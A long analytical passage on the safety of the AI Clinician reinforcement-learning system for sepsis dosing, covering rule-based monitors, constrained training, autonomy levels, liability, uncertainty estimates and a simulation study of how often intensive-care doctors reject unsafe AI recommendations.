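The guarantee that no dose that breaks a written rule reaches the doctor is easy to state and test, but it depends on correct measurements. A blood pressure from the wrong patient would give both the model and the monitor incorrect input. The monitor also needs an instruction for missing data, because scenarios C and D require a central venous pressure that staff may not have measured.

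However, the replacement dose may be poor, because the model calculates the value of each dose as if every dose will be available later. It might recommend less fluid now because its calculation includes a later dose that the monitor will block. Engineers can avoid this by applying the same limits during training, so that the Q-values reflect them. Retraining and monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone, and a hospital can count blocked doses to see whether the model is getting safer.

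Engineers call this kind of protection shielding. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, prefer to restrict the policy during training because they consider real-time corrections infeasible in medicine. Such corrections are infeasible once a drug is in the patient's blood, but this is a weak objection to shielding a program that only advises, because software can check a dose against four rules before it appears on the screen.

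### A separate budget for harm

In constrained optimization, engineers score the benefit and harm of treatment separately. They might count one point of harm for each unsafe choice, then look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total harm stays within a set limit.

The Lagrangian method is a common way to train a policy to stay within a budget of unsafe choices. It still uses a penalty but adjusts its size automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget. Festor and colleagues instead fixed the penalty at 30 and accepted however many unsafe choices resulted, rather than setting a limit in advance.

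A budget normally applies to an average. If it allows 0.1 unsafe choices per patient, a policy that makes ten for one patient and none for the other 99 meets it exactly. So a budget can limit the total harm without protecting every patient from a dangerous dose.

Satija and colleagues set a limit that required their policy to do at least as well as doctors on survival and, separately, on avoiding rare treatments. Where data were scarce, the policy also had to stay close to what doctors did. The limit helped when the team gave the algorithm a badly chosen goal, which was to avoid rare treatments and ignore survival. The ordinary method then scored 58.27 for survival, below the doctors' 64.78, while the constrained method scored 76.07. When both goals had equal weight, a plain penalty did just as well as the constrained method, which suggests that penalties can work if someone happens to choose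 the right size.

The formal guarantee is loose. With high probability, the new policy's value is at least the doctors' value minus ε × V_max / (1 − γ), where ε limits how far the policy may depart from the doctors' and V_max is the largest possible value. With γ at 0.99 and V_max at 100, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 100 points, which is half the scale. The measured results are more persuasive than the theorem. Being no worse than doctors would also be a poor standard for scenario A, where doctors made the unsafe choice 54% of the time.

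Yan and colleagues used fixed medical limits instead. They trained policies on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with costs for blood oxygen saturation below 92% and for urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. They also added a "guardian", a classifier that detects combinations of patient and dose unlike those in the records. A second budget limited how often the policy could reach such combinations.

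| | Doctors | Budget for oxygen and urine only | The same budget plus guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors' treatment | – | 0.004% | 54.9% |
| Measure of change in vasopressor dose | 4.34 | 50.5 | 4.34 |
| Estimated mortality | 6.32% | Not available | 1.38% |

Without the guardian, the constrained policy produced fewer unsafe oxygen and urine readings in the learned patient model, but it rarely agreed with doctors and changed the vasopressor dose wildly. A budget for unsafe readings is only as reliable as the model used to predict them, and the policy had probably found doses that looked safe only because the model had no data on them.

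The mortality estimate of 1.38% deserves the same suspicion as the AI Clinician's figure of 99.5, because it also comes from records and a fitted model. The theoretical guarantee is that the policy stays within its budgets and close to the best available result with a probability of at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, where β and δ are allowances for error. If both are 5%, that minimum is 70%. The proofs assume a particular type of guardian, but the team used a simpler approximation in the experiments.

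### Keeping patients safe between decisions

All these methods check safety when the program chooses a dose, but a patient can deteriorate before the next choice. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) let the program choose both the dose and the time of the next assessment.

The method adds a safety margin for the time between assessments. Suppose the limit for blood lactate is 8.5 mmol/L, a patient is at 7.0, and lactate could rise by 0.5 an hour. In four hours it could reach 9.0, so the program must reassess sooner or change the treatment. Reassessing after two hours would be acceptable, because lactate could reach only 8.0 by then.

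Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulator that they had fitted to one representative sepsis patient from MIMIC-III, with a limit of eight decisions per run. The table gives the share of 500 simulated runs that stayed safe:

| Training method | Equal intervals | Intervals chosen by the program |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety constraint (CPO) | 0.6% | 100% |
| Without a safety constraint (SAC) | 0% | 25.8% |

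The constraint was almost useless with equal intervals, and flexible timing was inadequate without it. The result for equal intervals is a concern for the AI Clinician, which works in fixed time steps, although the 0.6% figure probably reflects how demanding the simulated patient was more than a general problem with fixed intervals.

Even with a perfect score of no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate in the simulator could be about 0.6%. The safety measure also appears to cover only the period after hour 20. In theory, the method keeps the patient safe throughout treatment with a chosen probability, provided the margin is large enough. But in the experiments, the team replaced the calculated margin with a constant one to keep training stable.

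*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, offers a broader test, with simulators for single patients, clusters of similar patients and the whole population. It reports organ failure and lactate safety separately, so a loss on one is visible even when the other improves. The AI Clinician would need some adaptation first, because the sepsis simulator describes patients with six variables and has three continuous treatment controls.

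### When every dose breaks a rule

The four scenarios always leave some doses available, but adding more rules might exclude every dose. For example, a hospital might add a rule against giving any fluid to patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome. If such a patient had a MAP of 50 and a central venous pressure of 4, scenario C would exclude the five combinations without fluid and the new rule would exclude the other 20.

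| Method | What happens to this patient |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Nearly every dose loses the same 30 points, so the ranking hardly changes and the program recommends its favourite without a warning |
| Removing doses | No dose is left; careless code may return the first item on the list, which could be no treatment at all |
| Outside monitor | The program can withhold its advice and alert the doctor |
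| Budget for harm | The finished policy still produces a dose, because the budget applied to the average patient during training |

During training, some constrained methods, such as that of Satija and colleagues, can return "no solution found" when the data can't support the requested level of safety. This helps a developer, but not a doctor whose patient falls into an unnoticed gap in the data.

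A monitor is the best of these options for such a patient, provided a doctor is there to respond. Withholding advice doesn't resolve the conflict between the rules, and the patient still needs treatment within minutes. Clinicians should decide beforehand which rules can be overridden and in what order. If they can't agree, the screen should show the doctor the conflicting rules and the measurements that triggered them, with no recommended dose.

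## Choosing a level of autonomy and making the system report uncertainty

Withholding an unsafe recommendation protects a patient only if a doctor is there to choose another dose. The safety evidence a hospital needs therefore depends on how closely doctors supervise the AI Clinician. In a 2021 paper on autonomy, Festor and colleagues defined five levels of supervision and used the program to explain why safety evidence for such systems is hard to collect. In another study that year, a team that included some of the same researchers tried to measure how uncertain the program's advice was. Doctors would need such a measure before they could stop watching the program continuously.

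### Five levels of autonomy

| Level | Role of the AI | In sepsis treatment | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests decisions | Doctors can see the recommended dose | Human |
| 2 | Acts under permanent human oversight | The AI changes the doses while doctors continually check | Human |
| 3 | Acts without continuous oversight, with a human on call | The AI changes the doses and alerts a doctor when uncertainty is high | AI |
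| 4 | Acts with no human backup | The AI changes the doses alone | AI |

Level 0 is the baseline for judging performance and safety. Festor and colleagues compare level 1 to a satnav and level 2 to a car that keeps its lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. Their medical example of level 3 is a ventilator that adapts its support to wean a patient off the machine. They consider level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing at present and doubt it would ever be desirable in health care. The level alone doesn't show how dangerous a system is, since a robot that mows a lawn badly does far less harm than a car that drifts out of its lane.

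The paper doesn't assign the AI Clinician a numbered autonomy level. But in the uncertainty study, Festor and colleagues describe the system's output as a recommendation that a doctor may follow or ignore, which is level 1. The York model's workflow, in which the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the model's, is also level 1.

A system can be level 2 without being connected to a pump, because the definition also covers a human giving the dose the AI has chosen. If nurses gave the recommended dose unless a doctor objected, the hospital would be running a level 2 system regardless of how the software was labelled.

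Level numbers also differ between scales. Bitterman and colleagues published a scale in 2020, and *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary from Harvard, presents it as a guide for regulation and clinical evaluation. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists its five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The AI Clinician would be level 2 on this scale, because programs that recommend a decision are one level above programs that display information. The top level covers a system that can work alone in any medical setting, while Festor's level 4 covers only a defined use. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 3 covers a machine carrying out a task under a dentist's supervision, which is level 2 on Festor's scale.

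*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the machine can do physically, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable. The AI Clinician would be described as a system that takes no physical action, recommends a dose of each drug, and can go no further without human input than showing that recommendation on a screen. The doctor would approve or override it and remain accountable. This description is a line longer than a level number but much harder to misread.

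### What each step up would require

Festor and colleagues start from the principle that more autonomy calls for stricter safety requirements, but they give few details. The last column of this table is an inference from their definitions and the hazards of sepsis dosing.

| Step | What Festor and colleagues require | Evidence a hospital would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Little from the AI, provided that the team can work without it | Tests of whether seeing the advice makes doctors' doses better or worse |
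| 1 to 2 | An expert who reviews the output continuously and can take over | Tests of how the dose reaches the patient, and of how quickly the supervisor notices and reverses a bad one |
| 2 to 3 | A program that detects when its output may be wrong, and a human response within an acceptable delay | A threshold for calling a doctor, the share of bad doses that would not trigger a call, and a safe treatment to give while waiting |
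| 3 to 4 | A program that can handle every situation within its scope | Evidence for rare patients and faulty data, because nobody would correct an error |

The retrained AI Clinician chose an unsafe dose at about one decision point in 52. If the decision points were an hour apart, as seems likely, that is roughly one unsafe dose every two days for an average patient. At level 1, each unsafe dose would be a bad suggestion. At level 2, each would reach the patient unless the supervisor stepped in. At level 3, a doctor might not find out about it unless the program raised an alert.

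Level 2 is less cautious than it looks because it relies on someone paying attention to a program that is usually right. In the dental framework, the main risk at this level is failure to intervene. An intensive-care doctor with several patients can't continuously check one patient's doses, so the job would probably fall to the bedside nurse, who may not have the authority to overrule the program.

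Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should also require stronger evidence. Vasopressors act within minutes, and surplus fluid is slow to remove. A hospital might therefore reasonably set a different level of autonomy for each treatment instead of one for the whole program.

### Is level 1 as undemanding as it sounds?

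According to Festor and colleagues, a level 1 system needs to meet only "quite low" requirements because a malfunction should have minimal effect on doctors' ability to make good decisions, just as a driver can still follow the road signs if the satnav fails.

The comparison with a satnav is weak for sepsis because a driver can see that the satnav is directing the car into a river, but a doctor often has nothing similar to check a dose against. If specialists can't say which dose is right, a doctor will struggle to spot one that is moderately wrong. Experiments have also found that AI advice shifts the doses intensive-care doctors prescribe, so a malfunction can affect treatment even when the doctor makes the final decision.

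Habli and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that doctors gain little from the program if they work out their own dose first, but don't provide a check if they accept its dose without doing so. The York workflow is deliberately designed so that doctors work out their own dose first. This gives up some of the time the program might save in return for an independent opinion.

The satnav comparison has some merit at the extremes, since most doctors would probably notice a recommendation to leave a MAP of 45 untreated. Level 1 therefore lowers the risk from the four unsafe scenarios, but it offers much less protection in the disputed middle range, where the program is supposed to be useful. Bitterman's group was stricter and wanted closely supervised pilot testing in the clinic for any medical AI, including systems that only present data.

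### Why dosing is harder to assure than diagnosis

Diagnostic programs usually use supervised learning. Testers can compare a stroke detector's output with specialists' labels on brain scans and count the strokes it missed. Regulators have cleared some diagnostic systems to work alone. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives the examples of LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease, and ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays.

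Festor and colleagues give three reasons why the AI Clinician can't follow the same route. First, there is no gold standard for sepsis treatment, so testers have no agreed correct answers to check its recommendations against. Second, reinforcement learning normally improves by trial and error, which would be unethical on patients, and no simulator is realistic enough to replace them. Third, the effects of a dose are spread over time and hard to separate from the effects of illness. Blood pressure may respond at once and the kidneys after hours or days, while survival may become clear only weeks later.

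Programs that learn to play Atari games don't have these problems, because the screen shows everything that matters, the score is unambiguous, and losing harms no one.

This comparison also shows a weakness in the scale. Festor and colleagues put machines that automatically adjust an anaesthetic at level 2, because they act on the patient under supervision. But an anaesthetist chooses the target, and the machine works towards it. The AI Clinician has no target blood pressure, so its learned policy implicitly sets the intermediate goals of treatment. The paper says that autonomy arises when a system isn't working to a precise human specification. By that test, the AI Clinician is more autonomous than the anaesthetic machine, although it is one level lower on the scale. An assessor should therefore consider who sets the treatment goals as well as who gives the drug.

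York has since adapted AMLAS, its staged method for assuring learned components, to reinforcement learning. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) judge behaviour over a sequence of decisions, because an action can rarely be labelled safe or unsafe in isolation. They replace the usual training and test datasets with separate plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the system.

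They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle:

| | Requirement | 500 random runs | 250 runs that started near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general test and failed the targeted one, which is a good argument for having an independent team look for difficult cases. (Even the 15.51 is weak evidence, because an average below 20 doesn't show that every run stayed below 20.)

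Imrie and colleagues could run thousands of trials because they had a simulator they considered a perfect match for the vehicle and its surroundings. Nobody can test the AI Clinician that way, on 250 realistic virtual patients who start out close to shock. The hidden verification plan would be easier to apply to the AI Clinician, because an outside group could write its own unsafe scenarios and run them on another hospital's records.

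### Who answers for a bad dose?

The original table uses one column for both who makes the final decision and who bears the "burden of responsibility", and the entry for levels 3 and 4 is "AI". It is reasonable to say that the AI makes the decision at those levels, but a program can't compensate a patient or answer to a professional regulator.

Habli and colleagues assessed moral responsibility using two traditional conditions, that people control what they do and that they understand it and its likely consequences well enough. A doctor who accepts the AI Clinician's dose controls that final choice, but can't change how the program interprets the data and may not know why it recommended the dose. The developers and safety engineers can't fully specify or predict its behaviour on a ward either. Habli and colleagues concluded that nobody involved fully meets the two conditions. If so, it is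 too simple to say that the human is responsible at level 1, and naming the AI at level 3 doesn't settle who is responsible.

In England, legal liability tends to fall on the doctor. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the doctor to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. A patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in an opaque product, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor is easier. The employer usually pays, but only because the doctor was found to be at fault. The doctor could seek a contribution from the developer, unless the contract rules that out.

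Ibrahim Habli and Yan Jia, who helped write the levels paper, also worked on the later *When Doctors and AI Interact*. The later paper describes holding an AI system itself liable as some way off and possibly inappropriate. It also questions the idea that responsibility passes from doctor to designer as automation increases, since many people shape even a highly automated system.

Level 3 could leave the on-call doctor in the worst position. Lawton and colleagues point to Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react. The equivalent in sepsis is an alert that arrives after blood pressure has collapsed. Bitterman's group suggested that liability at this level should depend on whether the AI or the backup clinician caused the error. That would be hard to establish if the harm began before the alert and continued after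 it.

Doctors may also face pressure to accept the advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still consider the professional responsible when AI assists, but that courts might eventually find doctors negligent for ignoring a tool that has become standard. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that relying on a doctor's review shifts responsibility for safety away from developers without providing a dependable failsafe.

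Lawton and colleagues prefer programs that predict the effects of each option and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. This suits their diabetes example but would suit the AI Clinician less well, because its predictions of survival are among its least believable outputs. A simpler improvement would be to split the column in two, one for who makes the decision and one for the person or organisation accountable for it. A hospital that couldn't fill in the second column for level 3 wouldn't be ready to use the system at that level.

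### Two kinds of uncertainty

A level 3 system has to detect when its dose may be wrong. The type of network used in the York model can't do this unaided. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this type of network gives one average value for each action and no measure of uncertainty.

In the uncertainty study, Festor and colleagues distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the patient's course, so more data won't remove it. When it is high, the doctor should watch the patient closely, because the patient may do badly even with good treatment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or a poorly trained model, and the doctor should give the recommendation little weight when it is high.

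They adapted a method from *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019). The method estimates the spread of possible returns as a set of quantiles, rather than estimating a single Q-value. With three quantiles, 25%, 50% and 75% of returns fall below the respective values. For example, to learn the 75% quantile, training penalizes an underestimate three times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where three-quarters of the returns are lower.

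Many different networks could fit the same records. Let y_i(θ, x, a) be the estimate of quantile i from a network with weights θ, for a patient in state x who receives action a. Then:

epistemic variance = E_i[var_θ(y_i(θ, x, a))]

aleatoric variance = var_i[E_θ(y_i(θ, x, a))]

Here E is an average and var a variance, taken over the quantiles i or the plausible networks θ. The first formula measures how much the networks' estimates of each quantile differ, then averages the result over the quantiles. The second averages the networks' estimates of each quantile, then measures how spread out those averages are.

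An invented example has two doses and only two plausible networks:

| | Quantiles from network A | Quantiles from network B | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 1 | 19, 49, 79 | 21, 51, 81 | 1 | 600 |
| Dose 2 | 25, 30, 35 | 65, 70, 75 | 400 | 16.7 |

Both doses have an average value of 50, so an ordinary program would rank them equally. For dose 1, both networks predict that the outcome could be very good or very bad. For dose 2, each network predicts a narrow range, but the two ranges are far apart. The networks' estimates of each quantile differ by 40, so each lies 20 from their average, which gives a variance of 20², or 400. The averaged quantiles are 45, 50 and 55, which have a variance of 16.7. The two variances add up to 416.7, the variance of all six estimates together. Clements and colleagues proved that the two always add up to the total variance.

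A real model has too many plausible networks to examine them all, so Clements and colleagues sample two and take half the average squared difference between their quantiles as the epistemic variance. For dose 2 that would give 800, because the formula corrects for the tendency of two samples to understate the spread of the whole range.

### Grid worlds, then patients

Festor and colleagues first tested the method in two grid worlds, simple computer mazes with known right answers. In a 7 × 7 grid with no randomness, they kept only 1% of the training examples that started from the central square. Epistemic uncertainty was high in that square, as it should have been, and aleatoric uncertainty was low everywhere.

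The other grid, of 2 × 6 squares, had a cliff between the start and the goal. When the program moved along the edge, wind pushed it over 20% of the time. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher where the wind could still affect the outcome most, and fell as the program neared the goal. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in the far top corner, which the program had reached less often because it kept falling off the cliff.

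The team then applied the method to a version of the AI Clinician with 752 states and 25 actions, or 18,800 combinations. If this version used the 2018 data, which covered 17,083 admissions with about 14 steps each, it had about 13 examples per combination on average, and far fewer for unusual treatments. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in the most visited states and high only in rarely visited ones.

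That is encouraging, but it is close to the minimum one would expect. A hospital using a model with a fixed list of states and actions could get a similar warning by counting the patients behind each recommendation. The network's complexity would be justified only if it predicted errors better than that count. It might do so for a model like York's, which has no fixed list of states.

It's also unclear what "rarely visited" means. Festor and colleagues say in the text that the visits come from patient records, but in a figure caption they say the visits come from simulated runs of the learned policy. The difference is serious if the network trained on simulated patients, because a transition that only five real patients made could occur thousands of times in a simulation, and the network would become certain about it from those five patients' data.

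### What low uncertainty can hide

Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only "one-step" epistemic uncertainty. The networks learn from the reward at the current step plus an estimated value for the next state. Suppose a certain dose in a common state usually leads to a rare state, whose estimated value of 90 is little more than a guess. Both networks learn from that guess, so their estimates agree and the dose looks well supported.

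They also designed the method to help a program explore, which in a game means trying uncertain actions more often. A hospital needs a program that tries them less often. The formulas still work, but a developer who reused the algorithm without changing how it picks actions would have a program that sometimes chose a dose because little was known about it.

Confounding is a larger problem because more data doesn't remove it. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a similar program on 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They resampled the data to put confidence bounds on the value of each dose, then divided doses into accepted, rejected and unobserved. This is more useful than a single recommendation because it shows the doctor which alternatives are about as good and which have no data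 behind them.

The program rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actual choices with 99% confidence. Liu and colleagues found evidence that this was because the confidence bounds left out something important, not because doctors were wrong that often. Healthier patients get less treatment and survive more often, so when a state mixes healthier and sicker patients, the program learns to favour too little treatment. Liu and colleagues reduced this bias by grouping patients differently. The confidence bounds could not reveal the bias because resampling the same records reproduces it.

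An uncertainty score based on the amount of data would probably be low when the system recommends no treatment for severe low blood pressure, because the records contain many cases in which doctors left it almost untreated. A monitor with a written rule would catch that recommendation. A hospital would still need the uncertainty score for unfamiliar patients whom no rule covers.

### From a score to a call for help

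The 2021 study included a sketch of a screen that would show doctors a confidence score and the likely variability in the patient's outcome. It didn't set a threshold for calling a doctor, test whether uncertain recommendations were more dangerous, or try the method on patients from another hospital. Festor and colleagues still suggest that doctors could concentrate on the patients with the most uncertainty and leave the others "under the care" of the AI. The experiments come nowhere near supporting this level 3 autonomy.

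Zhao argues that uncertainty should change what a system does, for example by making it defer to a doctor or collect more information. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends choosing the threshold for deferring by plotting how the error rate falls as the system hands over more cases, then picking a point on the curve with clinicians. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and the system refers the 100 most uncertain to a doctor. If those include 15 of the unsafe ones, 5 remain among the other 900. If uncertainty were unrelated to safety, the doctor would see about 2 of the unsafe ones, and 18 would remain.

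Developers could already run this test on the AI Clinician, using the four unsafe scenarios to count errors. They would also have to consider the workload. With 20 patients and a new dose every four hours, the program makes 120 recommendations a day. A threshold that flags 10% of them would lead to 12 calls a day, or 48 if doses were set hourly.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) proposes a rule that also allows for confounding. The program calculates a range for the difference between two treatments, widens it to reflect how much unrecorded factors may have influenced doctors' choices, and makes no recommendation if the range includes zero. For sepsis, the program might defer very often. The developer also has to decide how much hidden influence to allow for, which can't be determined from the data.

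Recent intensive-care programs mostly use uncertainty to restrict their own choices. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2025) did this for ventilator settings with conformal prediction, which sets the level of caution from a model's errors on cases held back from training. They estimated from past records that 90-day survival would be higher than with other methods. The usual guarantee for conformal prediction also assumes that new patients resemble the held-back ones, which may not be true at another hospital. For sepsis doses, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses pessimism, which gives lower scores to actions that the data support poorly. It measures agreement with doctors, policy quality and safety on MIMIC-III, without testing on live patients. Pessimism may lead to a safer dose, but by itself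 it doesn't alert a doctor when the program has little relevant data for a patient.

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't determine what the pump should do between the alert and the doctor's arrival. A self-driving car can slow down and pull over, but stopping the vasopressor could be fatal for a patient in septic shock, and holding the last dose could be nearly as bad if blood pressure is falling fast. Clinicians would have to specify a temporary treatment for each kind of alert and a maximum response time.

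## Testing whether doctors catch unsafe recommendations

When a program only advises, a doctor has to notice a dangerous dose before it reaches the patient. Researchers at Imperial measured how often doctors do this in a simulated intensive-care unit. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 intensive-care doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations they saw and 29% of the safe ones.

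### Six patients and an invented program

The doctors worked in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor:

1. examined the patient and chose a dose of fluid and of norepinephrine for the next hour
2. rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves)
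3. saw the AI's doses, with four explanations
4. chose the doses again, and said again whether they wanted help
5. said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The order matches the York workflow, in which the doctor proposes a dose first.

The team wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using an AI, so that every doctor would face the same ones. They told the doctors this only afterwards. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which made 228 trials, 76 of them unsafe. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the doses, with fluid in mL per hour and vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

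| Patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pneumonia, very low blood pressure, little fluid so far | Fluid 900, vasopressor 0 | Fluid 40, vasopressor 0 |
| 2. Aged 84, urinary infection, 3.5 litres of fluid retained | Fluid 70, vasopressor 0.09 | Fluid 5, vasopressor 0.75 |
| 3. Eight days on a ventilator with Covid, new fever | Fluid 50, vasopressor 0.04 | Fluid 100, vasopressor 0.54 |
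| 4. Perforated bowel, already on 0.34 of vasopressor | Fluid 236, vasopressor 0.38 | Fluid 20, vasopressor 0 |
| 5. Infected, leaking heart valves | Fluid 30, vasopressor 0.02 | Fluid 278, vasopressor 0.47 |
| 6. Flesh-eating infection, 7.5 litres of fluid retained | Fluid 0, vasopressor 0.19 | Fluid 377, vasopressor 0.02 |

None of these six unsafe recommendations breaks any of the four rules from the 2022 study, so the doctors were catching errors that a monitor programmed with those rules would have missed. Patient 1 comes closest, with a MAP of about 54, but the rule for untreated low blood pressure applies only to recommendations of up to 20 mL of fluid per hour, and this one was for 40. Patient 4's recommendation is dangerous because it abruptly stops a drug that is keeping his blood pressure up, which no rule covers.

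The team's own clinicians wrote the cases and decided which doses were unsafe. When they tried the cases on other doctors in their research group, 93% of those doctors' ratings matched their own.

### Why the abstract says 92%

Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 83%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from 75% to 91%. The abstract's figure of 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice also includes trials in which the doctor let the advice stand and asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose.

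A senior colleague could plausibly catch the unsafe advice, but nobody tested this. The colleague might arrive late or also defer to the program. Doctors asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice, so many requests came from doctors who found the case hard and would have asked anyway. For a safety case, 83% is the better figure for what a doctor does alone, and 92% is an optimistic estimate for a ward where senior help is always available.

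The abstract also compares the 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors rejected. The two figures are not directly comparable because only the 92% includes requests for help, which followed 36% of safe recommendations. Doctors rejected or sought help with between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations, depending on how often they did both.

The question about stopping an automatic dose also fits level 2 better than level 1, where the dose the doctor finally prescribes is what matters.

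### Junior and senior doctors

| | Under 5 years in intensive care | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped unsafe advice | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for help | 94% | 91% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 70% | 28% |

The overall figure in the first row can't be right as given, because 79% and 83% can't average to 83%. In the paper, 55% of the doctors were senior, which means 21 seniors and 17 juniors, with two unsafe trials each. The percentages then correspond to 35 of 42 trials for seniors and 27 of 34 for juniors, a total of 62 of 76, or 82%. Either a trial is missing or a figure was rounded wrongly. The second row is consistent, with a total of 70 of 76, or 92%.

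The discrepancy is trivial, but the counts are too small to show much about seniority. The difference between 79% and 83% is only one or two trials. Only the difference in requests for help is large enough to rely on. Juniors seem to have compensated for lower confidence by asking for help, so a hospital that let them use such a program at night without a senior on call would lose much of that protection. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may need to be restricted to juniors who have access to senior advice.

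### Rejecting the advice but moving towards it

Doctors changed at least one of their doses in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. The average change was:

| After | Fluid (mL/hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 80 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe advice | 40 | 0.08 |

A shift of 0.08 is nearly the whole dose the team thought right for patient 2. Unsafe vasopressor advice was further from what doctors had chosen, so following it even slightly could change the dose a lot.

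To allow for this, the team calculated influence as (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose), which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10, sees advice of 0.75 and settles on 0.23. The influence is 0.13 / 0.65, or 0.2. If she still says she would stop the AI's dose, the trial counts as a success, even though her own dose has more than doubled.

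The AI's influence on doctors did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. This is the least reassuring result in the study, and an assessor of a level 1 system should give it at least as much weight as the 83%. One mitigating detail is that, for patient 2, the doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who wanted a colleague to check. The advice clearly changed doctors' vasopressor doses overall, but the effect was not apparent among those who didn't ask for help.

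### A nurse who argues

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse challenged the decision three times from a script. If the doctor had stopped the advice, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the doctor had, asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and raised their legal exposure if something went wrong. If the doctor had accepted the advice, the nurse argued against it.

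The doctor's decision didn't change in 36 of the 38 trials. In the other two, junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation now accepted it. None of the doctors who had accepted an unsafe recommendation changed their minds, but there were few of them. With so few trials, the true rate of persuasion could be from about 1% to 18%. If the 83% stopping rate was measured before the challenge, as the order of events suggests, the rate afterwards was about 80%.

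Pressure in a real hospital could be stronger, since it might come from a consultant or a hospital policy instead of three scripted remarks. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's limits and the legal position might have prevented both changes of mind.

### Explanations as a safeguard

Developers often propose explanations as protection against bad advice. The doctor is meant to see why the program chose a dose, notice when the reasons don't fit the patient, and reject it. The Imperial team checked whether doctors used explanations this way by recording where they looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 19 of the 38 doctors, because the eye-tracking glasses could not track the others reliably.

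The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important patient features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the program. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| Average fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
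| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 |

Doctors looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, mainly at the recommendation. The increase in looking at explanations was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often. Since they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, they may have just compared the recommended dose with their own.

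The experiment was a poor test of whether explanations help doctors catch unsafe doses, because each patient's explanations were identical for the safe and the unsafe dose, and there was no comparison group without explanations. Doctors caught most of the extreme errors without obviously relying on the explanations, but a good explanation might still help them catch a subtler error.

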